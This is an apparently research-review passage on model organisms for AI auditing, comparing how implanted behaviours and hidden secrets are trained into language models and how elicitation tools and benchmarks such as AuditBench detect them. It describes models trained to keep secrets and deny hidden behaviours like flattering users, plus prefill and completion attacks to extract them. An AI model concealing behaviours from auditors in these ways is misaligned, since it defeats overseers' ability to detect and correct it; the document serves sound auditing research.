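Besides mixing in other data, researchers can change the training objective, the stage at which they introduce the behaviour, or who writes the examples. They can also edit the weights after training. Szablewski and colleagues compared several of these options in the same suite of models they used to test data mixing.

### One behaviour, seven recipes

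The suite contains 61 model organisms. The researchers used seven recipes to train each of the three behaviours (cake facts, Italian food and submarines) into two small chat models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, which makes 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in different orders, and the last five are extra submarine models trained on data from a different source.

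Six of the seven recipes are post-hoc, meaning they start from a finished chat model. They are SDF, example chats and DPO, each with and without unrelated data, as in the mixing comparison. The seventh, integrated DPO, builds the behaviour into the model's ordinary post-training.

All versions of a behaviour had similar expression rates, but the rates differed greatly between behaviours. The OLMo submarine models mentioned submarines in about three quarters of relevant answers, while the Italian models favoured Italian food in only about 12%. The cake models fell in between, at 23% to 31%. Reaching these rates took little training. For example, the unmixed SDF cake model on OLMo was trained on only 960 documents, compared with 40,000 in the full cake corpus. This short training may be one reason most tools struggled with the cake models.

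The researchers tried to identify each behaviour with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. For oracles and steering, one language model guessed the behaviour from the tool's output, and another graded the guess. For the two lenses, a judge marked which of the top 100 tokens were relevant, and the score was the total probability of the relevant tokens. This judge already knew the behaviour, so lens scores are weaker evidence that a real auditor would succeed.

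### Imitating answers and comparing them

In transcript training, the model sees a user's question and an answer that shows the behaviour, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. DPO, which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023, instead uses pairs of answers to the same question. For each pair it lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

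Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the other one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences between the two models. The loss falls when the model favours $y^+$ over $y^-$ more than it did at the start.

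Anything that makes both answers more likely by the same factor leaves this loss unchanged. In the cake pairs, the two answers differ only in one fact. If both begin "Preheat the oven to" and then continue with 450°F or 350°F, the shared opening adds the same amount to both logarithms and cancels out. A constant bias towards baking words lowers the training loss on nearly every passage of a synthetic document, but it should barely lower this loss on such a pair. In the Italian and submarine pairs, only the preferred answer mentions a dish or a submarine, so making those words more likely everywhere would lower the loss.

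If this reasoning is right, DPO should leave a weaker trace for cakes than for submarines. This prediction is an inference from the formula, and the suite wasn't designed to test it.

### Building the behaviour into post-training

Post-hoc DPO still adds the behaviour at the end, with a dataset that is wholly or half about one subject. Integrated DPO adds it during preference training. OLMo's developers published the model from before this stage, along with the roughly 378,000 answer pairs they used for it. Szablewski and colleagues altered this dataset so that a small part of it carried the behaviour, then reran the whole stage from the earlier model. They wanted to approximate what would have happened if the original data had contained the behaviour.

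The researchers changed the data differently for each behaviour. For Italian food, a language model rewrote the preferred answers in existing pairs about food, which affected 1.2% of the dataset. The submarine pairs came from another preference dataset, again with rewritten answers, and made up 1.8%. The cake pairs were new and made up 2.4%. They had first tried swapping the labels on pairs where the rejected answer happened to show the behaviour. They gave this up because few behaviours appear this way in existing data, and because swapping reversed labels that recorded which answer was more helpful or safer.

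With activation oracles and steering, the integrated model was the least or second least readable version of every behaviour, on both base models. The logit lens gave a different result for Italian food, where the integrated model had the highest score of all seven recipes. These are the logit-lens scores for OLMo, each from the model's most readable layer, for the integrated recipe and the three unmixed post-hoc ones:

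| Recipe | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Post-hoc DPO | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| SDF | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

Many of the small values are within the noise, possibly including the Italian exception, which comes from the middle layer. Szablewski and colleagues describe the logit-lens scores for this behaviour at that layer as no better than the noise floor. The larger gaps are less likely to be noise. Post-hoc DPO left submarine words easy to detect and cake words almost undetectable, as the argument from the loss predicts. But transcript training did the same, so the contrast may be due more to the behaviours than to DPO.

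The suite can't show that integration itself makes a behaviour harder to read. In the integrated cake dataset, about 40 unrelated pairs accompany each cake pair, compared with one in the mixed post-hoc version. The integrated run also used a quarter of the learning rate and many times more pairs in total. A post-hoc DPO model trained with the same 40-to-1 mixture would help separate these factors. The Gemma versions are only loosely integrated, since the researchers put Google's finished chat model through OLMo's preference stage.

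### Rankings that change with the setup

The training recipes ranked in much the same order on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but not for cakes, and the submarine results were mixed. A developer therefore can't assume that the hardest recipe on one base model will be the hardest on another.

The source of the training data mattered too. Szablewski and colleagues retrained five of the OLMo submarine models on newly generated pairs instead of rewritten answers from existing datasets. The new models mentioned submarines about as often as the originals but were generally less readable, though the difference varied between recipes and tools. The researchers don't know which feature of the data caused this.

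In all these comparisons, the tools had a reference model. When the researchers applied oracles to the Italian models' own activations, without subtracting the reference model's, accuracy was roughly the same for every recipe. The large gaps between recipes appeared only with activation differences. The choice of recipe may therefore matter less for an auditor who has only the finished model, although the tools also performed worse without a reference.

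### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation takes fewer resources, and it produced the student models in the mixing experiments. Szablewski and colleagues used each trained organism as a teacher, which answered each question on the relevant subject once. They then trained a clean chat model on those answers, stopping when the student showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher.

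OLMo teachers always had Gemma students, and vice versa, to avoid subliminal learning, the effect behind the cat model. Subliminal learning seems to require a teacher and student with the same or a very similar base model. With different base models, the student should learn the behaviour from the content of the answers rather than from hidden patterns in them.

Students were much harder to read than the models that the researchers had trained directly:

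| Type of organism | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of SDF teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

On average, students of post-hoc DPO teachers were even less readable than the integrated models (6.0% versus 10.8%). This gap is weak evidence, however, because at one of the two layers tested, models with a different behaviour could score as high as 6.4% by accident. Scores this low also make a poor benchmark on their own, because a benchmark on which tools almost always fail can't separate a slightly better tool from a slightly worse one.

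Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training data are stylistically unnatural. They call this "one possible explanation" and did not test it. A student learns from answers in the teacher's ordinary style, so it wouldn't pick up the unnatural style.

Another possibility is that the students' data were less concentrated. The post-hoc transcripts were written to show the behaviour, whereas the researchers gave students all of a teacher's answers, including those without it. A teacher with the Italian food preference shows it in about one answer in eight. A student that leaned towards Italian words everywhere would do worse on the other seven, so training would discourage a constant bias. This would fit the overfitting hypothesis, and researchers could test it by giving students only the answers that show the behaviour.

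Neither explanation easily accounts for another group of students, whose teachers were ordinary chat models prompted to show the behaviour. These teachers also wrote in their usual style and showed the behaviour in only some answers, yet their students were among the easier ones to read. The high scores may be because the prompted teachers, and some of their students, sometimes brought up the behaviour in unrelated conversations. Still, learning from another model's answers doesn't by itself guarantee a weak trace.

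### Measuring what else the training changed

A model organism can show the right behaviour at the right rate and still be unlike any model a developer would release. Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore compare each organism with the model it came from on four other measures. By their count, none of eleven earlier studies fully reported how well its organisms could chat.

| Property | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
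| General knowledge | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Organism's accuracy divided by the original's |
| Chat quality | Open questions with graded answers (MT-Bench) | Organism's grade divided by the original's |
| Natural reasoning | A judge guesses which model wrote a maths solution | 2 × (1 − judge's accuracy) |
| Natural activations | Patchscope on average activation differences | 1 − share of relevant tokens |

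A score of 1 means that the organism matches the original, and higher values count as 1. For example, if the judge identifies the author of 75% of the maths solutions, the reasoning score is 0.5. The clinical models that Wang, Bau and Wallace trained also have a score for accuracy on general medical questions.

Wang, Bau and Wallace first applied these measures to Pando, a public collection of model organisms that each follow a hidden rule for recommending whether to buy a car. One rule is to recommend any car built in 2010 or earlier. They tested 80 models that Pando's developers had trained to output only "yes" or "no". On average, these models kept 86% of the original model's chat quality and scored 0.47 for natural reasoning. When Wang, Bau and Wallace used DPO to teach the same rules to fresh copies of the original model, the averages rose to about 94% and 0.88.

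DPO had a similar advantage in the clinical models. Each model had one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The DPO versions kept more of the original model's medical accuracy than the supervised versions, by 0.10 to 0.17 on the normalised scale.

This experiment added a supervised term to the DPO loss to directly raise the probability of the preferred answer. Plain DPO rewards only the gap between two answers, so the probability of the preferred answer can fall as long as the other one falls faster. When Wang, Bau and Wallace used the plain loss, many models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words. For the treatment bias, 43% of responses contained no usable answer. Adding the supervised term cut this to 0.5%.

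It isn't clear why DPO did less damage. The researchers suspected it was because DPO inherently discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, so they added an explicit penalty for this to supervised training. The penalty made the model acquire the biases more reliably but didn't measurably protect its other abilities.

### Moving the weights back

Weight merging takes a finished organism and moves its weights part of the way back to the original model:

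$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{tgt}}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original weights, $W_{\text{tgt}}$ is the model organism's weights, and $q$ is the fraction of the change from training that merging keeps. If training raised one weight from 1.0 to 1.5, merging with $q = 0.8$ sets it to 1.4. For a LoRA model, this means multiplying the added weights by $q$, which requires no further training.

Wang, Bau and Wallace tracked how one model with the treatment bias changed as $q$ decreased. The unmerged model chose the aggressive treatment for 72% of young patients. At $q = 0.8$ the rate was no lower, and the model still didn't choose such treatments more often for other patients. The rate fell below the 60% that the researchers required only when $q$ was 0.6 or less. As $q$ decreased over its whole range, the medical accuracy score rose from 0.82 to 0.97 and the reasoning score from 0.91 to 1.

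A likely reason the behaviour survives is that the model picks whichever option has the highest score. If training put the aggressive option far ahead, losing a fifth of that lead doesn't change the choice, while every unwanted side effect also shrinks.

Merging gave the best overall scores for all three biases, but beat unmerged DPO by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Merging also often weakened the bias too much. Only 58 of the 315 merged versions met the researchers' requirements for the behaviour, compared with 34 of the 72 unmerged DPO models.

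Merging may also do little about the trace. To a first approximation, multiplying the weight change by 0.8 shortens the activation difference without changing its direction. ADL rescales its vectors before reading them, so it could recover the same tokens. Diff Mining ranks tokens by how much their scores rose, and a uniform reduction wouldn't change that ranking either. Wang, Bau and Wallace couldn't test this on their clinical models, which already had almost no trace. An SDF cake model would be a better test.

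### When damage hides a behaviour

Narrow training can make a behaviour too easy to find, but damage to the model can make it too hard to find. For example, if an auditor asks why a Pando model recommended a car, a model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" may give no reason because it can no longer explain itself. A normal chat model with the same rule would still be able to.

Damage can affect white-box methods as well. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their abilities. Its performance had a rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality. These 19 models differ in recipe and behaviour, either of which could affect both how well the logit lens works and how much ability a model keeps. The Pando results are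 stronger evidence because each rule appears in two models. The logit lens also tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality improved most after retraining. Most of the other tools showed no reliable relationship.

In the clinical models, the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. For 163 models, Wang, Bau and Wallace measured how many of the tokens from the Jacobian lens were relevant to the bias, then correlated this with the model's abilities:

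| Bias | Correlation with chat quality | Correlation with medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low doses for Asian patients | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Arthritis diagnosis for women | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | −0.49 | −0.33 |

Two models chose the biased answer to one question about an Asian patient. In the more accurate model, the lens returned words such as "minimal" and "minimizing" beside the mention of the patient's race. In the less accurate model, it returned only the race, so an auditor would have learned what triggered the bias but not what the bias was.

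The negative correlations could arise if heavier training both damaged the model and made its bias more prominent. The positive ones could arise if a damaged model no longer represented its reasons clearly. Neither explanation has been tested, and Wang, Bau and Wallace stress that their results are only correlations. The models' scores were also more weakly related to an auditing agent's success, the outcome an auditor would care about most. Of 60 such correlations, one remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

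Given these results, a benchmark designer can't judge an organism by its trace alone. An elicitation method's failure on a damaged model may be a poor guide to how well it would work on an undamaged model with the same knowledge.

### Damage in public collections

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note posted on LessWrong in June 2026, reports tests of three public collections of model organisms: models trained to play characters, models with emergent misalignment, and AuditBench, whose models have hidden behaviours such as deferring to users. Most kept their general knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably and were worse at predicting web text than the original models. Nearly all became less consistent in their stated preferences. None stayed close to its original model on every test.

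Some AuditBench models also had trouble reasoning. The original Qwen model used its thinking format correctly every time, but the version trained to defer to users did so 56% of the time and sometimes filled the thinking section with stray tokens. One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, using a new chat format, and that this probably explained the failures. AuditBench's main results came from Llama models.

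The finding most relevant to artificial salience is that SDF models leaked their training data. The synthetic documents for AuditBench described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from SDF models on prompts that were not about PRISM-4, and 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the model's hidden behaviour as a fact. When the model trained to flatter users was asked what had inspired an author to write a book, its answer was PRISM-4's tendency to offer personalised praise.

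Together, these figures imply that about 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour without any reason to. An auditor would expect one or two such disclosures in 50 similar completions. The models had been further trained not to confess their behaviour, so training a model to keep a secret doesn't necessarily remove the unprompted mentions that SDF can cause.

A group of independent researchers commented that they had turned this kind of leakage into an auditing tool. They have an organism complete many short openings, then rank the completions by how much less likely they are under a reference model than under the organism. They report that an auditor with this tool detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any other tool tested so far. The tool may work much worse on a model that doesn't repeat its training data.

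Another commenter objected to the word "fried". They argued that a model trained to be poetic or humorous will naturally follow precise instructions less often, and that predicting web text is a poor test for a chat model. On this view, most of the organisms are still competent assistants, but their behaviours are more salient than is ideal for an auditing test. The criticism weakens the evidence of general damage but does not explain the PRISM-4 leaks.

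### Cost, scale and imperfect measures

Szablewski and colleagues needed about four hours on four H100 processors to train each model with integrated DPO, compared with about half an hour on a single older A100 for a post-hoc run. This is manageable for a model with 1 billion parameters, but the compute required grows with model size. Integrated DPO also requires the original post-training data, which many developers don't publish. Distillation doesn't require that data, only a post-hoc teacher, its answers and a second short training run.

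Szablewski and colleagues chose harmless behaviours and acknowledge that their base models are probably too small for more sophisticated ones, such as deception. A preference for Italian food, for example, requires no planning or concealment. They also didn't train any of the models to deny their behaviour, so the results don't show how integrated training or distillation would affect a secret like the Taboo word. The researchers expect behaviours introduced at earlier stages, such as pretraining, to be even harder to detect, but they changed only the preference stage.

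Wang, Bau and Wallace warn against optimising for their measures of realism, as does Arcadia Alignment. Setting $q = 0$ in the merging formula gives the original model, which has perfect scores on all four extra measures and none of the behaviour. Models score better on these measures the more they resemble the original, but a model that acquired a bias during ordinary training might also reason differently from its predecessor. If a developer keeps only the organisms with no readable Patchscope tokens, another tool might still find the trace.

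A low readability score doesn't prove that a test model is realistic. Integrated and distilled organisms are often harder to read than post-hoc ones, but none of these studies includes a behaviour that a model picked up naturally and whose content the researchers knew for certain. Without one, they can't tell whether a 6% success rate is more realistic than 41%, or whether the hardest organisms are harder to read than models that picked up their behaviour naturally.

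## What elicitation benchmark scores can and cannot show

An elicitation benchmark score depends on the quality of the method, the artificial salience of the implanted fact, and the model's condition after training. Writing these as separate terms shows which conclusions a score can support.

### One score, three causes

Let $A(m,o)$ be the success rate of method $m$ on model organism $o$. A simple model of it is

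$$A(m,o) = q_m + s_m\,a_o - d_m\,c_o$$

Here $q_m$, the number researchers want, is the success rate the method would have on an undamaged model that holds the fact as it holds ordinary knowledge. The artificial salience of the fact is $a_o$, and $s_m$ is how much the method gains from it. In the last term, $c_o$ is how far training damaged the model or taught it to conceal the fact, and $d_m$ is how much that hurts the method.

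Real effects are unlikely to add up this neatly, but the formula states the confound precisely. The experimenter observes $A$ and wants to know $q_m$, but one observation can't determine three unknown terms. Testing the method on more organisms doesn't solve the problem, because each organism has its own unknown salience and condition, and nobody has shown that $a_o = 0$ for any organism.

Comparing two methods on the same organism helps only partly:

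$$A(1,o)-A(2,o) = (q_1-q_2) + (s_1-s_2)\,a_o - (d_1-d_2)\,c_o$$

If both methods gain equally from salience and lose equally from damage, the last two terms vanish, and the ranking is correct even though both scores are wrong. If the methods differ in either respect, the ranking depends on the organism.

### How two methods can swap places

As an invented example, suppose that one method reads activations and succeeds on 20% of ordinary facts, while another only prompts the model and succeeds on 35%. Salience helps the activation reader more, with $s = 60$ points compared with 10 for prompting. The experimenter implants the same fact in two undamaged models, and its salience is 0.8 in the post-hoc organism and 0.1 in the integrated one.

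| Method | Ordinary knowledge | Post-hoc organism | Integrated organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads activations | 20% | 20 + 48 = 68% | 20 + 6 = 26% |
| Prompts | 35% | 35 + 8 = 43% | 35 + 1 = 36% |

The activation reader scores 25 points higher than the other method on the post-hoc organism and 10 points lower on the integrated one. It trails by 15 points at zero salience but gains 50 points on the other method per unit of salience, so the ranking reverses at a salience of 0.3.

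If salience had instead added 30 points to both methods' scores, the activation reader would score 50% and prompting 65%. Both scores would be far too high, but a developer would still choose prompting. A developer who trusts the 68% in the table chooses the activation reader, which works on 20% of ordinary facts, while prompting works on 35%. Researchers who use the benchmark to decide what to improve next would make the same mistake repeatedly, because any change that made a method better at detecting salience would look like progress.

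Inflation is harmful even when it raises every method's score by the same amount. An auditor who finds no secret needs to know how likely the method was to miss one, and would be too confident if the method scored 65% on the benchmark but its real success rate was 35%. A single reliable test on ordinary knowledge would reveal this shared error and allow every score to be corrected, but when methods gain by different amounts, each one needs its own correction.

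The gain $s_m$ should depend on what a method can access. Methods that compare two models should gain the most, and methods that read only the finished model should gain less. Methods that only use prompts should gain nothing unless the shift changes what the model writes. This ordering is a guess based on how the methods work, and none of the benchmarks below measured $s_m$.

### The secret-keeping benchmark

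Cywiński and colleagues built their October 2025 benchmark from three families of models. Taboo and User Gender models withhold information they inferred from their training data. In the third family, Secret Side Constraint, each prompt contains an ordinary request and a second instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. The model follows both instructions but refuses to reveal the encoded one. It learned to do this from about 43,000 examples.

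A small language model acts as the auditor. It sees one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one elicitation method, then makes one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. On the harder set of prompts, the user directly demands the secret, and a refusal gives the auditor no clues.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, the Taboo and User Gender models had no unrelated chat in their training data. The best methods for User Gender and the encoded instructions were prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the start of the assistant's reply, or of the user's next message, and lets the model continue. Both kinds succeeded more than 90% of the time, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. For Taboo, white-box methods (the logit lens and sparse autoencoders) did best. Prefill attacks only prompt the finished model, and the white-box methods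 read its activations, so none of these methods compares two models.

As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the white-box methods to the original models, which had not been trained on the secrets, and gave the results to the same auditor. On the easier prompts, where the reply itself contains clues, these results didn't help the auditor, except with the encoded instructions. They helped slightly there because the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. The control shows that the white-box signal came from fine-tuning, but not whether it was knowledge of the secret or a bias towards it, because the original model has neither.

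The change to the training data is more informative. When unrelated chat made up about 90% of the data, the best white-box method for Taboo identified the secret word only 4% of the time on the harder prompts. The secrets and tools were the same kind as before, so this looks like a direct effect of salience on a benchmark score. Another possible explanation is that the extra chat made generic refusals more common. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct request without representing its secret at all, which leaves nothing in the activations to find.

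The encoded instructions are the part of the benchmark least exposed to artificial salience. Each prompt contains a different instruction, and the test uses instructions the model never saw in training. Fine-tuning may have biased the model towards decoding Base64, but not towards any particular answer. Prefill attacks scored highest on this part even in the earlier version, which is better evidence that they work than their success on User Gender.

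### Activation oracles on the same secrets

Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after a stretch of activations. All the activations came from ordinary chat models. The researchers then asked the oracles about the secret-keeping models, using one fixed question per family.

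On the harder prompts, the oracle identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method scored 52%. The oracles also matched or beat the best black-box method in two of the three families. They read the finished model's activations and needed no reference model.

The two results have different weaknesses. On Taboo, neither the prompt nor the refusal hints at the word, so the oracle can't find it by reconstructing the text, which is the problem *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes. The word must come from what fine-tuning put into the model, so artificial salience could explain the result. On the encoded instruction task, artificial salience can't reveal the answer, but the answer is in the prompt, and an oracle could recover the encoded text and decode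 it. The oracle leads other white-box methods by 17 points on Taboo and 7 on the encoded instruction. A larger lead on Taboo is what one would expect if oracles gained from salience, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the gap to measure that gain.

Karvonen and colleagues also used oracles to compare two models. They fine-tuned six models on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad financial, medical or sports advice. The oracle received the activation difference on the first ten tokens of a harmless prompt, and an agent used the oracle's descriptions to guess the subject of the training. Its guesses received an average grade of about 2 out of 5, the same as with ADL and slightly better than with prompting alone. A guess can earn a 2 by identifying only the general subject of the training, which is the information that a trace of narrow training provides.

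A further experiment tested facts that are more like ordinary knowledge. The researchers trained models on 500 short texts about each of 100 invented people, covering six attributes such as favourite food and country of origin. The oracle then read the activations on "My name is Maria Silva" and answered questions about her. A constant bias might reveal that the training concerned personal profiles, but it can't encode which of the 100 people likes pizza. Accuracy was only about 14% on the open-weight models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Either low salience or weak knowledge would explain these scores, since the models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

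### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark that deliberately varies the training recipe. Each of its models is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Eliciting these behaviours is similar to eliciting implanted facts, because asking the model directly doesn't reveal them.

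The researchers taught each behaviour either by SDF, using 40,000 documents that describe a model with the behaviour, or by training on 3,000 example chats mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained the models not to confess, either by supervised training on evasive replies or by Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate sets of good and bad examples and so also penalised confessions. Combining these methods gave four recipes, which they applied to 14 behaviours to produce 56 models.

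An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and could use one additional tool. It submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a helper model to write varied prompts. Depending on the tool, the target model then continued plain text with no chat format (58.0%), wrote the user's next message (53.2%) or completed a reply that the helper had started (51.6%). Without the helper, these techniques did no better than chat, partly because agents neglected them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

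None of the tools compares two models. The five white-box tools read or steer the finished model, and their value depended heavily on the recipe:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | White-box average compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| SDF | Supervised | 6.7 points higher |
| Example chats | Supervised | Within 1 point |
| SDF | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
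| Example chats | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

The average in the top row includes steering towards honesty, which scored 11 points below chat alone because it made models admit to faults they didn't have. The other four white-box tools must therefore have averaged about 51%, compared with 40% for chat alone.

White-box tools beat plain chat under one recipe and lose to it under others, so the rank swap in the invented example also appears in measured results. The cause is less certain. The gap between the first two rows is consistent with SDF making a behaviour artificially salient, because the two groups learned the behaviour differently. But SDF models also confess more readily, and the researchers didn't match the recipes on how strongly the models showed the behaviour. Salience from the documents can't explain the gap between the two SDF rows, because Sheshadri and colleagues froze the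 weights that held the behaviour before training the models not to confess. Only the concealment training differs between those rows. In the formula, this is a change in the model's condition.

The black-box results do not fit the ordering suggested earlier. With the helper model, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on SDF models with supervised concealment training and 82.6% on those with KTO. On models trained from chats, text completion brought modest gains, which largely disappeared with KTO. Sheshadri and colleagues note that completing plain text matches the format of SDF training. The tool may work because of the leakage that Arcadia Alignment found in these models. If so, a method that only prompts the model benefited most from the way the researchers implanted the behaviour, and the usual worry that salience favours white-box methods is incomplete.

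Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest recipe and 22.2% on the hardest, example chats with KTO. On that recipe, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If the researchers had used only SDF models with supervised concealment training, they would have concluded that most of the tools help.

### Knowledge that nobody implanted

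*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested elicitation on knowledge that models got from ordinary training. Chat models from Chinese developers often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or give false answers. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and have learned to suppress it.

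The main experiments used two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Another language model wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics. The researchers kept the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, subject to limits per topic. They used 10 to tune the methods and the other 90 to test them.

The censored model had no implanted fact to serve as an answer key, so the researchers built a key themselves. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship, answer each question 20 times, and split the answers into single facts. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and that a second model from a different developer confirmed, which left more than 1,500. For a question about symbols used to commemorate Tiananmen, the facts include candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue. A grader then counted how many of these facts each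 answer from the censored model stated or contradicted.

Three methods did best. In plain text completion, the model continues a transcript that contains an evasive answer from a "Chinese AI", then a comment that an objective AI would reply differently, and finally the label "Unbiased AI". Few-shot prompting puts 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. Honesty fine-tuning trains the model to be candid about subjects unrelated to China. When it answered each question ten times, the smaller Qwen model normally revealed 26% of the facts, and 73% after honesty fine-tuning. Since the training data didn't mention the censored topics, the facts must have come from the model's own knowledge.

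Text completion and few-shot prompting also worked on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, but no method removed all false answers.

Several of these methods may work by disrupting concealment more than by encouraging honesty. Filling the context with random chat also made answers more truthful, and so did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. The effect of few-shot prompting peaked at 16 examples and declined with more.

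### Where the rankings disagree

The censored models and the implanted secrets reward partly different methods:

| Method | On implanted secrets and behaviours | On censored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing plain text | Best tool in AuditBench, with a helper model | Among the best |
| Starting the assistant's reply | Over 90% on two of the three secret-keeping families | Clearly helpful |
| Writing the user's message | Over 90% on the same two families; second in AuditBench, with a helper model | Worse than asking plainly |
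| Filling the context with examples | Largely ineffective | Among the best |
| Sparse autoencoders | Among the best on unmixed Taboo models; little help in AuditBench | No clear evidence of help |

The success rates of over 90% come from the version of the secret-keeping benchmark without mixed-in chat.

Having the model write the user's message was one of the most successful ways to extract implanted secrets, but on both Qwen models it produced less honest results than a plain question did. Casademunt and colleagues found that the smaller model tends to stop almost immediately, while the larger one finishes the user's message and then writes a censored answer to it. An example from AuditBench suggests why the method works better on implanted behaviours. When a model trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked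 at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Narrow training may make the invented users point towards the secret because its examples contain many users of one kind. Ordinary post-training includes users of every kind, few of whom would supply the censored facts. This explanation fits both results, though neither group of researchers tested it.

In-context examples show the opposite pattern. Cywiński and colleagues filled the prompt with dialogues in which an assistant breaks its promise to keep a secret, but their models still did not reveal their secrets. Casademunt and colleagues used honest answers to general questions as examples, and the censored models became much more truthful. The difference may come from the examples rather than from how the models acquired their secrets. Cywiński and colleagues also suspect that their models' context windows were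 too short for the attack to work.

The censored-model study covers few activation-reading methods, so it provides little evidence about whether such methods' scores on implanted facts carry over to censored models. The researchers examined one sparse autoencoder and found that most of its features merely reflected the words in the text. They didn't test activation oracles or the logit lens.

Linear probes had some success on a related task, detecting false answers. The researchers trained them on pairs of identical statements, one given with an instruction to be accurate and the other with an instruction to be inaccurate. On the smaller Qwen model, the probes distinguished true from false answers about censored topics nearly as well as the model itself did when asked to grade them. On the larger one they did somewhat worse. Nobody had implanted these facts, so artificial salience can't explain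 the result. It shows that activations carry information about whether an answer is true, but not that a method can extract the missing facts from them.

The censored models are an imperfect test of ordinary knowledge. They acquired the knowledge naturally, but developers trained them to avoid these topics, which may also have made the topics unusually prominent. The answer key includes facts that a Qwen model may never have learned, so a model that omits a fact isn't always concealing it. The choice of questions also affects which methods do well. The researchers preferred questions that models sometimes answer truthfully to ones that models always refuse. They expect that always-refused questions would have favoured abliteration, which removes the model's internal direction for refusing. All the questions concern Chinese politics and history, much of it widely documented, so the results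 may not extend to obscure facts or to information that a model conceals without having been trained to.

### Reading scores in one direction

One response to the confound is to give a method's failures more weight than its successes. If a method can't find a fact that training has made artificially easy to find, it probably can't find an ordinary one, whereas a success might be due to the salience. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that success on an easily elicited organism reflects the organism's weakness rather than the method's strength.

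Rearranging the formula shows when this is valid:

$$q_m = A(m,o) - s_m\,a_o + d_m\,c_o$$

If the model is undamaged and hasn't learned to conceal the fact, the last term is zero. If salience also never hurts the method, $q_m$ can't be higher than the observed score, so the score is an upper limit on how well the method works on ordinary knowledge. In the invented example, a score of 68% is a weak limit because the real value is 20%, but a score of 5% on the same organism would have shown that the method works poorly on ordinary knowledge.

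A high score on implanted secrets can be a poor guide to how well an elicitation method works on other kinds of knowledge. Having the model write the user's message scored over 90% on implanted secrets but failed on censored knowledge.

The other half, that failure counts against a method, is less certain because the last term is often not zero. For example, the damaged car-buying models answer only "yes" or "no". The invented people show a subtler problem. A model that can name Maria Silva's favourite food when asked openly but can't answer a yes-or-no question about it may not store the fact in a form an oracle could read.

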